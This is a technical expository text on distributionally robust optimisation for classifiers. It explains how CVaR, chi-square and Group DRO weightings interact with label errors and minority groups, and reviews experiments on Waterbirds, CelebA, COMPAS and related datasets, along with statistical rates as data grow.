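Mislabelled examples don't always have higher losses than minority examples. A model that relies heavily on the background may give a waterbird on land only a 1% chance of being a waterbird, which is a loss of 4.6. Some label errors also have low losses, because they follow a pattern the model has learned. If the two losses in the example are swapped, so that the minority has 3.0 and the errors 1.5, the weights swap too, and DRO favours the minority as its designers intended. CVaR at 0.04 puts all the weight on the minority, and chi-square at ρ = 0.5 gives the minority a weight of 5.16 and the errors 2.83.

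This advantage tends to shrink, though, because the extra weight on the minority lowers its loss. If the model stays 95% sure of the true class on the mislabelled examples, their loss stays at 3.0, and the minority examples fall to the same loss once the model gives their correct labels a probability of 5%. Beyond that point the mislabelled examples have the higher loss again, and CVaR at 0.04 starts moving its weight to them while the model still gets almost every minority example wrong. The softer sets keep helping the minority for longer, but a growing share of the weight goes to the mislabelled examples.

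So the order of the losses at the start of training is a poor guide to who will benefit. The equal-size argument applies most strongly when the model is good at the majority and has partly improved on the minority, as one hopes it will be towards the end of training.

### An adversary that sees only the inputs

The exchange argument assumes that the weight may depend on both the image and its label. Suppose instead that it may depend only on the image, so that w(x, y) becomes w(x). In an infinite population with purely random label errors, every kind of image occurs many times, and a fraction ε of the copies has a wrong label. The adversary must give all these copies the same weight, so the share of wrong labels after reweighting is E[w(x) · ε] = ε · E[w(x)] = ε, whatever the radius.

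The adversary now responds to the average loss over all copies of an image. With 4% random errors, a gull that the model labels correctly with 95% confidence has an average loss of 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 3.0 ≈ 0.17. A minority image whose correct label gets only 22% has an average loss of about 1.45. The adversary therefore upweights the minority image, and it can't single out mislabelled copies because their losses are averaged with those of the correctly labelled ones.

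Hard examples remain, because an odd camera angle is part of the image and appears in every copy. Systematic errors remain too. If half of one hospital's labels are wrong and its X-rays have a recognisable look, an adversary with access only to the images can still raise that hospital's weight.

With a finite training set, most of the benefit is lost even for random errors. In a dataset like Waterbirds, each image occurs once, with one label. A function that can take any value on each of 1,000 different images can give weight 25 to each of the 40 mislabelled ones and zero to the rest. It doesn't need the labels as an input, because the images can be chosen by their losses. If all 1,000 images in the example are different, every number in the table stays the same.

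The infinite-population result therefore carries over only if something forces similar images to have similar weights, and even that may not be enough. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* discusses earlier work that limits the adversary to smooth functions of the input. It argues that even under this limit, the set of allowed weightings grows with the data and stays large enough to pick out mislabelled and hard majority examples.

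## When worst-case training returns the ordinary classifier

The weights in the last section depend on how the losses rank the examples. Sometimes this ranking hardly matters, because worst-case training leads to the same classifier as ordinary training. This can happen when we count a classifier's mistakes instead of measuring its loss, or when a network is large enough to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

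### Counting mistakes

The 0-1 loss is 1 if a classifier's answer differs from the recorded label and 0 otherwise. Its average is the ordinary error e, the share of examples the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier misses the recorded labels of a mislabelled gull, an oddly photographed gull and a waterbird on land, each has a loss of 1, so the adversary gains nothing by shifting weight from one to another.

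Hu and colleagues proved that under this loss, the worst-case error in an f-divergence ball depends only on e and never falls as e rises. In any allowed weighting, we can replace the weights on the mistakes with their average, and do the same for the correct answers. The total weight on the mistakes stays the same, and because f is convex, averaging cannot increase the divergence. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, one for mistakes and one for correct answers, and the problem reduces to finding the largest share q of the total weight that the mistakes can receive.

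For CVaR, no weight can exceed 1/α, so the mistakes can receive at most e/α of the total, and never more than all of it:

worst-case error = min(1, e/α)

For chi-square, a share q means a weight of q/e on each mistake and (1 − q)/(1 − e) on everything else. The divergence is then

½[e(q/e − 1)² + (1 − e)((1 − q)/(1 − e) − 1)²] = (q − e)² / (2e(1 − e))

Setting this equal to ρ gives

worst-case error = e + √(2ρ · e(1 − e))

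until the value reaches 1, at e = 1/(1 + 2ρ). This is the limit from the last section on the weight that any set of a given size can receive, with the mistakes as the set. The curve is concave, so its slope is smallest at the end, where it equals ρ + ½. It therefore rises all the way to 1.

So the worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error, except for ties at 1. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, state the consequence for training: any classifier with the lowest ordinary error on the training set also has the lowest worst-case error there. (Estimating the worst-case error accurately can still take more data.)

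### Two classifiers

Suppose 10% of the data belongs to a minority group. Classifier A misclassifies every minority example and no others, so its ordinary error is 10%. Classifier B is wrong on 12% of the examples in each group. Someone who cares about the minority would choose B, but CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so minimizing it favours A.

B does not beat A at any radius. A wins at α = 0.2, but that value is too large for the guarantee to cover a 10% group, which requires α ≤ 0.1. At α = 0.1 and every smaller value, both classifiers score 1, so making the ball wide enough to cover the minority only produces a tie.

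Real classifiers can behave like this too. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training on Waterbirds with Group DRO, which uses known group labels and weights whole groups. After tuning, the ordinary model had 97.0% average accuracy and 63.7% worst-group accuracy, while the Group DRO model had 93.5% and 91.4%. With the 0-1 loss, CVaR at α = 0.2 would be lower for the ordinary model (0.15) than for the Group DRO model (0.325). At α ≈ 0.0117, the level that covers the waterbirds on land, it would be 1 for both.

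Label errors make these ties more common. In the thousand-example dataset from the last section, a perfect classifier disagrees with the 40 wrong labels, so its measured error is 4%. Its worst-case error is 1 under both CVaR at 0.04 and chi-square at a radius of 12, the settings that only just cover the minority. A classifier that also misclassifies all 40 minority examples has the same worst-case error.

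This matters for tuning even if one trains with a different loss. Hu and colleagues point out that choosing the regularisation strength by worst-case 0-1 error gives the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

### What carries over to cross-entropy

Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as the logarithmic loss (also called cross-entropy), because the 0-1 loss is hard to optimise. Hu and colleagues prove two results for such losses. One shows that the worst-case solution gives the same answers as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution, but it needs strong assumptions:

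- The learner knows the true training distribution and may pick any measurable function as its model.
- The function f in the divergence is differentiable, which excludes CVaR, whose f jumps to infinity.
- The loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising it with no limit on the model gives the most accurate classifier.
- The loss treats the classes symmetrically. The logistic, hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses all qualify.

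The conclusion can also fail on inputs to which the adversary gives zero weight. A worst-case solution may make any prediction there, although at least one solution is optimal on those inputs too. KL weights are always positive, so this exception doesn't arise for bounded losses.

The proof uses the same kind of exchange as in the last section. Suppose there are many copies of one image, 70% labelled "waterbird" and 30% labelled "landbird". A model that answers "waterbird" has a higher loss on the "landbird" copies, so the adversary gives them more weight. But if the "landbird" copies held more than half of the weight, the model would switch its answer to "landbird". The "waterbird" copies would then have the higher loss, and the adversary could raise the loss by moving weight back to them. The adversary can therefore make the model less confident, but it can't change the model's answer.

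This outcome may not be bad. The most accurate classifier for Waterbirds relies on the bird and is right on all four groups, so finding it would solve the problem. With no limits on the model or data, returning the ordinary optimum hurts a minority only if the same input has different correct labels in different groups, such as a phrase that is friendly in one dialect and rude in another. The errors on Waterbirds come from limited data and imperfect training, which this result doesn't account for.

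Hu and colleagues' other result covers finite data and limited models, including deep networks, when the loss is differentiable and the model has a single numerical output. Under these conditions, any stationary point of worst-case training (a point where the gradient vanishes) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The slope of this steeper loss is the original slope multiplied by the adversary's weight, which never falls as the original loss rises. For linear models with a convex loss, the stationary point is the global optimum of both problems.

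If the adversary gives some weight to examples on the decision boundary, a convex, calibrated loss that depends only on the margin stays convex and calibrated when the adversary's weights make it steeper. KL weights always meet this condition. Weights like those of CVaR at 0.04 in the thousand-example dataset would not, because they are zero for every loss below 3.0 and the loss at the boundary is 0.69.

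Hu and colleagues conclude that worst-case training has the same goal as ordinary training, which is to find the best classifier for the training distribution. The theorem is weaker than this conclusion, because the steeper loss depends on the adversary's weights at the solution and so can't be written down in advance, and because a limited model can learn different classifiers under two calibrated losses. A steeper loss might help a minority with high losses, but it also makes the model more sensitive to outliers such as label errors, and Hu and colleagues expect it to do more harm than good. They make an exception for regression, where the training loss is usually also the measure of success, so worst-case training can provide the intended robustness if the data contain no outliers.

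### One weight per category

Hu and colleagues remedy this by dividing the data into categories and allowing one weight per category instead of one per example. This assumes a group shift, with the categories as the groups. The user supplies the categories, which could be the class labels, subtypes of a class (such as influenza A, B and C), or the times and places at which the data were collected.

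For chi-square, as long as no weight would become negative, the worst-case risk is now

R + √(2ρ) · (standard deviation of the category risks)

where R is the ordinary risk and larger categories count for more in the standard deviation. The extra term is zero for a classifier that does equally well on every category. With the minority and the majority as the two categories, this reverses the ranking of A and B:

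| Weighting | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| CVaR at 0.2, one weight per example | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chi-square at ρ = 0.5, one weight per example | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Chi-square at ρ = 0.5, one weight per category | 0.40 | 0.12 |

A's score stays at 0.40 because its mistakes make up exactly one category. B's mistakes are spread over both categories, so the adversary can no longer pick them out. It also can't pick out label errors if they are spread evenly across the categories, but it can if they are concentrated in one.

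Hu and colleagues tested linear models on eight datasets, using a KL ball with a radius of 0.5. They considered shifts in class proportions on all eight and in subclass proportions on four, making twelve comparisons. Training with one weight per example gave a higher ordinary error than ordinary training in all twelve, though in one case by only 0.1 points. Its worst-case error over categories was higher in nine, equal in one and lower in two.

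With one weight per category, worst-case training gave a lower worst-case error over categories than ordinary training in eleven of the twelve and practically the same error in the other. This was expected, since the test used the same categories and radius as the training. On a letter-recognition task with the letters merged into two classes, worst-case training lowered the worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0% but raised the ordinary error from 17.5% to 34.2%.

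The version with one weight per example achieved the lowest worst-case cross-entropy, so the optimisation worked, but the lower loss didn't lead to fewer mistakes. Hu and colleagues suspect outliers were the reason, although they didn't check which examples received the weight.

### Networks that fit every label

If a model's loss is zero on every training example, its weighted average loss is zero under any weights. Such a model is optimal for ordinary training and for DRO at every radius. With the logarithmic loss, a network's loss can only approach zero, but large networks get very close, even on mislabelled examples.

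As the losses shrink, the adversary's weights stay as unequal as before, but there is almost no loss left to reweight. If every loss falls to a tenth of its value, the chi-square weights stay exactly the same, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the losses. CVaR's ranking of the examples doesn't change either.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton tested whether fixed class weights influence which of the many perfectly fitting models training finds. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and counted how many new images each network classified as dogs. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the weights and the predictions. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently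 weighted models assigned the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the labels in each class. The network fitted the flipped labels too, and the weights again made little difference. Removing examples from one class did change its predictions, so the composition of the training set still mattered. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a 2025 replication with small synthetic datasets and CIFAR-10, also found that weighting had a strong effect early in training that later faded.

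A short calculation shows why the effect fades. Let the margin m be the model's score in favour of the recorded label. When m is large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w turns it into

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

So a weight of w has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin. For w = 256 this is about 5.5, which is large compared with a margin of 10 but small compared with one of 1,000. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing the margins. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for linear classifiers, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same boundary, the one that maximises the smallest margin.

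DRO changes its weights during training, so it needs a more general result. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers any method that assigns weights at each step and then reduces the weighted loss. Its simplest theorem concerns a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than examples and linearly independent inputs. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. The reachable parameter settings form a space with as many dimensions as there are examples, and exactly one setting in that space fits every label. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge to that setting, whatever weights were used.

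For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that weighted and ordinary training also end up making nearly identical predictions on new inputs. This theorem assumes that every weight settles at a value above zero, which CVaR can violate because it gives most examples no weight. The theorem for linear models holds without this assumption if the loss still reaches zero. All of these results are for training that continues indefinitely, and networks of ordinary width may behave differently.

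Weights can still affect the classifier under a different loss function, such as one Zhai and colleagues discuss that falls as a power of the margin, m^(−k), instead of exponentially. A weight w then divides the margin by w^(1/k) instead of subtracting a constant from it, so its effect does not fade as the margins grow.

### Early stopping and strong regularisation

Reweighting has a lasting effect if something prevents the network from fitting all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways to prevent a complete fit when training with Group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" and "nothing" are a misleading clue. They either stopped training after a few passes through the data or applied a strong L2 penalty to large parameters. For Waterbirds, they raised the penalty coefficient from 0.0001 to 1. The table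 gives worst-group accuracy on new data.

| Setting | Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Default | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Ordinary | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | Ordinary | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

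Sagawa and colleagues say that Group DRO does not improve results under default settings. That fits CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds Group DRO gained almost 17 points even though both models fitted the training set perfectly. So the theory for infinitely long training does not fully explain how real networks behave.

Regularisation alone made ordinary training worse on Waterbirds and CelebA. With a strong penalty, the ordinary model correctly classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images on Waterbirds, against 97.5% for Group DRO. When a network cannot fit every training example, the weights on the examples influence which ones it gets wrong.

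The kind of regularisation matters too. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which stops the margins from growing without limit, restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the margins and didn't restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, but they could not explain why. Zhai and colleagues prove that in wide networks trained with squared loss, an L2 penalty too weak to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data leaves the predictions close to those of ordinary training.

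### When reweighting can do damage

These results imply that DRO can do only limited harm, as well as limited good. A network that memorises every label learns the wrong ones under ordinary training too, so extra weight on them changes little in the end. Extra weight on label errors can do harm when some losses stay well above zero, either because the model cannot fit every example or because training stops early. Hu and colleagues' linear models were in this position, which may be why they made more mistakes when single examples were weighted than under ordinary training.

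Reweighting also needs these conditions to help the minority. The penalty or early stop that keeps a network from memorising 56 waterbirds on land also keeps it from memorising wrong labels, so their losses stay high and the adversary keeps giving them weight. Group DRO can benefit from regularisation with less of this problem, because it gives a mislabelled example the same weight as the rest of its group.

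It also means that the radius alone does not determine how strongly DRO changes a model. The same ball can have a large effect after ten passes through the data and almost none after a thousand. For fixed weights, Byrd and Lipton similarly see no principled way to choose an L2 penalty or stopping time that produces the intended effect. Sagawa and colleagues chose theirs by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Without such labels, choosing by worst-case 0-1 error over the ball selects the model with the lowest ordinary error, apart from ties.

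## Experiments with label errors and with the radius

In 2021, Zhai and colleagues directly tested whether outliers such as label errors cause the trouble. They removed outliers from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, added new ones, and retrained the model each time.

### Removing and adding outliers on COMPAS

The training set covers 5,049 defendants. Race and sex define four overlapping groups: White, Others, Male and Female. Zhai and colleagues trained a small network with ordinary training, CVaR and chi-square DRO. As mentioned earlier, accuracy under both kinds of DRO swung from one epoch (a pass through the data) to the next. Both also scored below ordinary training, on average and on the worst group.

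They then trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this with a fresh model until they had deleted 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both kinds of DRO trained stably and performed well. Finally, they flipped a random 20% of the remaining labels, about 810 of them. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both kinds of DRO lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

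The weights may explain why the flips hurt DRO more. At α = 0.5, the value that worked best on the original data, CVaR gives weight 2 to the half of the examples with the highest losses and zero to the rest. If all the flipped labels fall in the high-loss half, their share of the weight rises from 20% to 40%. Where the data are sparse, the wrong labels can then easily outweigh the right ones.

The deletion experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting by loss also removes hard and minority examples. Ordinary models predict only about 69% of new cases correctly, and a model that accurate would mispredict about 1,550 of the 5,049 training outcomes. Most of these outcomes probably reflect behaviour that was hard to predict rather than recording mistakes. Deleting the 1,000 examples with the highest losses removes much of the tail that DRO trains on, which should make DRO more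 stable whatever the tail contains. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may delete good examples and miss some outliers.

The flipping experiment doesn't have this problem, since the flipped labels are certainly wrong. But it starts from data with the highest-loss examples already removed, so the flipped labels probably stand out more than real errors would.

The damage was also smaller when the right epoch could be chosen. When Zhai and colleagues tuned each method on the original data and kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, ordinary training reached 68.8% on the worst group, CVaR 68.2% and chi-square DRO 67.3%. DRO had little to gain, because the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy was only half a percentage point below its average accuracy.

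### Swings between epochs on CelebA

CelebA is a better test, because ordinary training does very badly on one of its groups. The task is to say whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. Zhai and colleagues defined 16 overlapping groups by combining hair colour with eight attributes, such as male, old or wavy hair. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%.

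They trained each model for 30 epochs and measured how much its test accuracy varied between epochs. The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points, along with the accuracy at the best epoch, which they again chose using group labels.

| Training | Variation in average accuracy | Variation in worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy, best epoch | Worst-group accuracy, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
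| Ordinary | 0.73 | 8.59 | 95.0% | 53.9% |
| CVaR | 11.53 | 21.47 | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Chi-square DRO | 8.88 | 19.06 | 83.9% | 67.8% |

Worst-group accuracy varies a lot even under ordinary training, so some of that variation may come from the small size of the group. The variation in average accuracy is more informative because average accuracy is measured on the whole test set. This variation was about 16 times as large under CVaR as under ordinary training.

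At their best epoch, however, both kinds of DRO raised worst-group accuracy by more than 12 points, as intended, while lowering average accuracy by 11 to 12 points. The swings alone don't prove that label errors were responsible, because CVaR at α = 0.1 learns from only 40 of the 400 images in each training step, which would make training noisy even with perfect labels.

### The best α and the smallest group

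For CelebA, the guarantee for small groups requires an α of at most about 0.0085, but Zhai and colleagues found that much larger values worked better. CVaR did best at α = 0.1. Chi-square DRO did best at the radius that corresponds to α = 0.25 in their formula. Variants of both methods that leave out the highest losses also did best at α = 0.25.

The best settings, α = 0.1 for CVaR and α = 0.25 for chi-square DRO, are closer than they seem. The paper's formula turns α = 0.25 into a chi-square radius of ½(1/0.25 − 1)² = 4.5. Putting all the weight on a group that makes up a share a of the data gives a chi-square divergence of ½(1/a − 1), which equals this radius when a = 0.1. Both methods could therefore put all the weight on any tenth of the data, but not on a group as small as the blond men.

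Zhai and colleagues guess that outliers make up about 0.5% of CelebA. Assuming these are all label errors, we can roughly calculate the effect of a smaller α. The limits in the table follow from CVaR's cap of 1/α on each weight.

| α | Images that get any weight | Weight on each | Most the errors can receive | Most the blond men can receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0085 | about 1,390 | 117 | 59% | 100% |
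| 0.1 | about 16,300 | 10 | 5% | 8.5% |
| 0.25 | about 40,700 | 4 | 2% | 3.4% |

At α = 0.0085, the errors and the blond men can't all get the maximum weight. If the errors have the higher losses, they get 59% of the total weight, which leaves at most 41% for the blond men. At α = 0.1, each blond man can get ten times his normal weight even if every error does too. The errors then get 5% of the total, which the correctly labelled images can more easily outweigh.

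Competition from label errors could explain the gap, but so could the small number of images that a low α leaves for each training step. A batch of 400 images contains 3.4 blond men on average, and at α = 0.0085 CVaR would base each step on about that many images. The published sweep covers α from 0.05 to 0.3, so it doesn't show how much this would hurt training.

The larger α also weakens the guarantee. Losses are never negative, so a group of share a can have a risk of up to α/a times the CVaR, which is almost 12 times for the blond men at α = 0.1. The size of the minority therefore gives a radius at which the proof works, which can be far from the radius at which training works best.

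Performance can also change abruptly with α. CVaR's accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% at α = 0.1 but 49.9% at α = 0.2, which was 4 points below ordinary training (though the confidence intervals overlap). Zhai and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to find the better value, so knowing a lower bound on the group's size was not enough in practice.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method that also gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, but chooses them only once. Just Train Twice (JTT) has two stages:

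1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps, and collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E.
2. Train a new model on a dataset in which each example in E appears λ times and every other example appears once.

The second model therefore minimises

λ · Σ over E of ℓ_i + Σ over the rest of ℓ_i

Stage one stops early because a model that memorised the training set would leave E empty. At λ = 1, the method is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues choose λ and the stopping time by the final model's worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels.

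In the thousand-example dataset from earlier, the model gives the recorded label a probability below one half on the 40 label errors, the 40 minority examples and the 60 hard examples, so all 140 go into E. With λ = 20, the label errors and the minority examples each get 22% of the weight, the hard examples get 33%, and the 860 easy examples share the remaining 23%. As λ grows, these shares approach those of CVaR at α = 0.14. JTT thus starts from the same kind of selection as CVaR, but doesn't give a very wrong prediction more weight than a slightly wrong one.

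JTT keeps the extra weight on the minority to the end, whereas CVaR moves its weight away as the minority's loss falls. This may be one reason JTT did substantially better than CVaR in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments (a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not), JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ordinary training, closing 75% of the gap to Group DRO, and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

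### Random label errors

Stage one does not distinguish a waterbird on land from a mislabelled gull. In 2023, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tested how much this matters by adding different amounts of random label noise to the training sets of Waterbirds and CelebA. It compared ordinary training, CVaR, JTT and an adversary restricted to simple weightings, which can raise the weight of images that share a background but not of an arbitrary list of images. JTT did about as well as the restricted adversary without added noise, but with noise, training against the restricted adversary gave clearly higher worst-group accuracy than the other methods on both datasets.

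The same paper uses a synthetic dataset to show which examples JTT selects. Every example has a core feature that follows the true label, a spurious feature that usually agrees with it, and a long list of random numbers. Some of the recorded labels are flipped. JTT gave extra weight mostly to the examples with flipped labels. The second model used the random numbers to memorise both these and the minority examples, and relied on the spurious feature for the rest.

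The set-up suggests why the flipped examples dominate. A flipped majority example contradicts both the core and the spurious feature, whereas a minority example contradicts only the spurious one. A first model that uses both features is therefore more likely to misclassify the flipped example. The restricted adversary could use only a few features at a time, and no small set of features separates flipped labels from correct ones. It gave extra weight only to the minority, and its learner relied on the core feature. (The test suits this adversary well, because random flips have no feature in common.)

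In 2026, Jo and colleagues published a test with exact levels of label noise. It includes Group DRO and AFR, but not CVaR, chi-square DRO or JTT. AFR trains an ordinary model and then retrains its last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy on clean test data.

| Flipped training labels | Group DRO, Waterbirds | AFR, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA | AFR, CelebA |
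|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 59.5% | 67.7% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 54.8% | 58.8% |

Label errors can explain Group DRO's fall even though the method can't single out a mislabelled image. If the groups come from the recorded labels, flipped majority images end up in the minority groups, as in the earlier example with 5% noise. At 10% noise, about 350 landbirds on land would join the roughly 50 remaining waterbirds on land, and about 87% of that group would be label errors. If the groups come from the true labels instead, each contains about 10% errors, and Group DRO would still give extra weight to the errors in the smallest groups.

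These noise levels are high. Only QuickDraw and the stricter count for ImageNet reach 10% among the published error rates for ordinary test sets. Jo and colleagues were also presenting a rival method, which weights training images by how closely they resemble a small, correctly labelled validation set. With 30% of the labels flipped, it still reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. The noisy training data, combined with that validation set, must therefore contain enough information to train a much better model than Group DRO or AFR produced.

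### Where upweighting high losses helps

Without added noise, CVaR often does better than ordinary training. The main comparison in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.0% | 75.5% | 86.6% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 64.7% | 81.3% |
| CivilComments | 57.2% | 60.2% | 69.4% |

CVaR lowered average accuracy by less than a point on Waterbirds and not at all on CivilComments, but by 13 points on CelebA. It also kept its advantage on CivilComments when the data were divided more finely into 72 groups, such as toxic comments that mention both women and Christians, scoring 56.5% against 52.8% for ordinary training. Zhai and colleagues had earlier found no clear difference between DRO and ordinary training on CivilComments. In the word-prediction study by Hashimoto and colleagues, chi-square DRO also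 helped speakers of the minority dialect.

The benefit disappeared on two datasets where the shift doesn't follow known groups. On satellite images from later years than the training data, CVaR had an average accuracy of 51.5%, compared with 53.3% for ordinary training, and its accuracy on the worst region was also slightly lower. On tissue slides from new hospitals, CVaR averaged 66.8%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary training.

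These methods can still work when many labels are wrong. In Coloured MNIST, a model learns to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The dataset's creators flip 25% of the labels on purpose and print the digits in red or green. Jo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 3.4% for ordinary training, 67.3% for JTT and 73.1% for Group DRO. A model that recognised every digit would score only about 75%, because the test labels contain flips too.

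JTT can tolerate the flipped labels here because the colour matches the recorded label in 80% of the training images, while the digit matches it in only 75%. A first model that relies on colour misclassifies the 20% of images with the unexpected colour, and only about a quarter of those have flipped labels, the same share as in the rest of the data. The model doesn't use the digits, so it doesn't single out the flipped examples. The result is the opposite on the synthetic dataset because the first model there already uses the core feature, so the flipped examples have higher losses than the minority examples.

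### Choosing a model without group labels

Most of these gains come from models chosen with group labels. Zhai and colleagues also selected the CelebA training epoch without group labels, using either the highest average accuracy or the lowest CVaR on validation data. Both DRO methods used α = 0.2, which was not the best value for either. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Training | Chosen with group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR |
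|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| Chi-square DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% |

Chi-square DRO was the best of the three by almost 10 points when models were chosen using group labels, but the worst by at least 17 when they were chosen without them. A method whose accuracy varies widely between epochs produces some good models but also many bad ones, and neither selection rule separated them. Choosing by CVaR didn't help even for the model trained to minimise CVaR. A low CVaR limits the worst group's loss, but the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest worst-group loss.

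*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports a similar dependence on group labels when all the settings are tuned, not just the epoch. When a tenth of the group labels were available for validation instead of none, CVaR's worst-group accuracy rose from 63.9% to 74.1% on Waterbirds and from 33.6% to 63.2% on CelebA. JTT's rose from 62.7% to 84.4% on Waterbirds and from 42.1% to 80.3% on CelebA.

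## Statistical error and excess risk as the data grow

The calculations so far used a fixed training set. As the number of examples n grows, some methods shrink the radius of the uncertainty set in proportion to 1/n. Others keep the radius fixed, which gives the adversary more examples and therefore more ways to distribute its weight.

### A radius that shrinks with the sample

For chi-square, the worst-case risk equals the average loss plus √(2ρ · Var), as long as no weight would become negative. Replacing ρ with ρ/n gives

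worst-case risk = average loss + √(2ρ · Var / n)

Here √(Var/n) is the standard error of the average loss, which is roughly how far a random sample's average typically is from the population average. The formula adds √(2ρ) standard errors to the sample's average loss. When ρ = 1.92, it adds 1.96 standard errors, so the worst-case risk is the upper end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval.

At such small radii, the choice of f hardly matters. If each weight is 1 + u, where u is small and averages zero, then f(1 + u) is close to f′(1)u + ½f″(1)u², and the first term averages to zero. KL and chi-square both have f″(1) = 1, so they give the same formula. CVaR is an exception because its f is flat up to the cap and infinite beyond it.

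Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, show that for chi-square uncertainty sets, the average loss plus √(2ρ · Var) is an upper bound on the worst-case loss at any radius, even when some weights reach zero. They therefore suggest penalizing the variance of the losses in training.

In the thousand-example dataset, ρ = 1.92 means an actual radius of 0.00192. A label error then gets a weight of about 1.26, a minority example 1.11 and an easy example 0.98. With 100,000 examples in the same proportions, a label error's weight falls to 1.03, so reweighting does almost no damage through the errors but also gives the minority almost no help.

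Under the limit on a group's total weight, the adversary can give at most 5.2% of the weight to a group that makes up 4% of 1,000 examples. The group's share could vary by this much by chance, since random samples of 1,000 would mostly contain between 28 and 52 minority examples. The uncertainty set therefore protects against an unlucky sample, but not against a shift that makes the minority half of the data, which would require giving each minority example 12.5 times its original weight.

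Duchi and Namkoong likewise let the radius shrink as ρ/n when the goal is good average performance on the training distribution, and keep it fixed when the goal is robustness to distribution shift.

### Statistical error at a fixed radius

When the radius is fixed, the worst-case risk computed from a sample estimates the worst-case risk in the whole population. The speed at which this estimate improves depends on how steeply f grows. For a divergence of order k, f(t) grows like t^k. Let k* = k/(k − 1). Duchi and Namkoong show that the worst-case risk is then

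min over η of { c · (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*) + η }, with c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k)

where the plus sign turns negative values into zero. Only losses above the threshold η count, and the formula raises the amount above η to the power k*. When k is close to 1, this power is large and the result depends mainly on a few very high losses, which a sample can easily miss.

The worst-case risk of the trained model provably approaches the lowest achievable worst-case risk at the rate n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to a logarithmic factor.

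| Order k | k* | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (chi-square) or more | 2 or less | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 1.1 | 11 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times |

A simple case shows where the slow rates come from. If a classifier makes a mistake with probability 1/n, a sample of n examples has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, and the worst-case error computed from that sample is then zero. The true worst-case error for chi-square at ρ = 0.5 is 3.3% when n = 1,000 and 0.1% when n = 1,000,000. For k = 1.5 at the same radius it is 6.0% and 0.53%, so the underestimate shrinks more slowly as n grows.

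Duchi and Namkoong also prove lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors, so no method can beat them on every distribution. But many problems are easier than the worst case. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the trained model's parameters converge at the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

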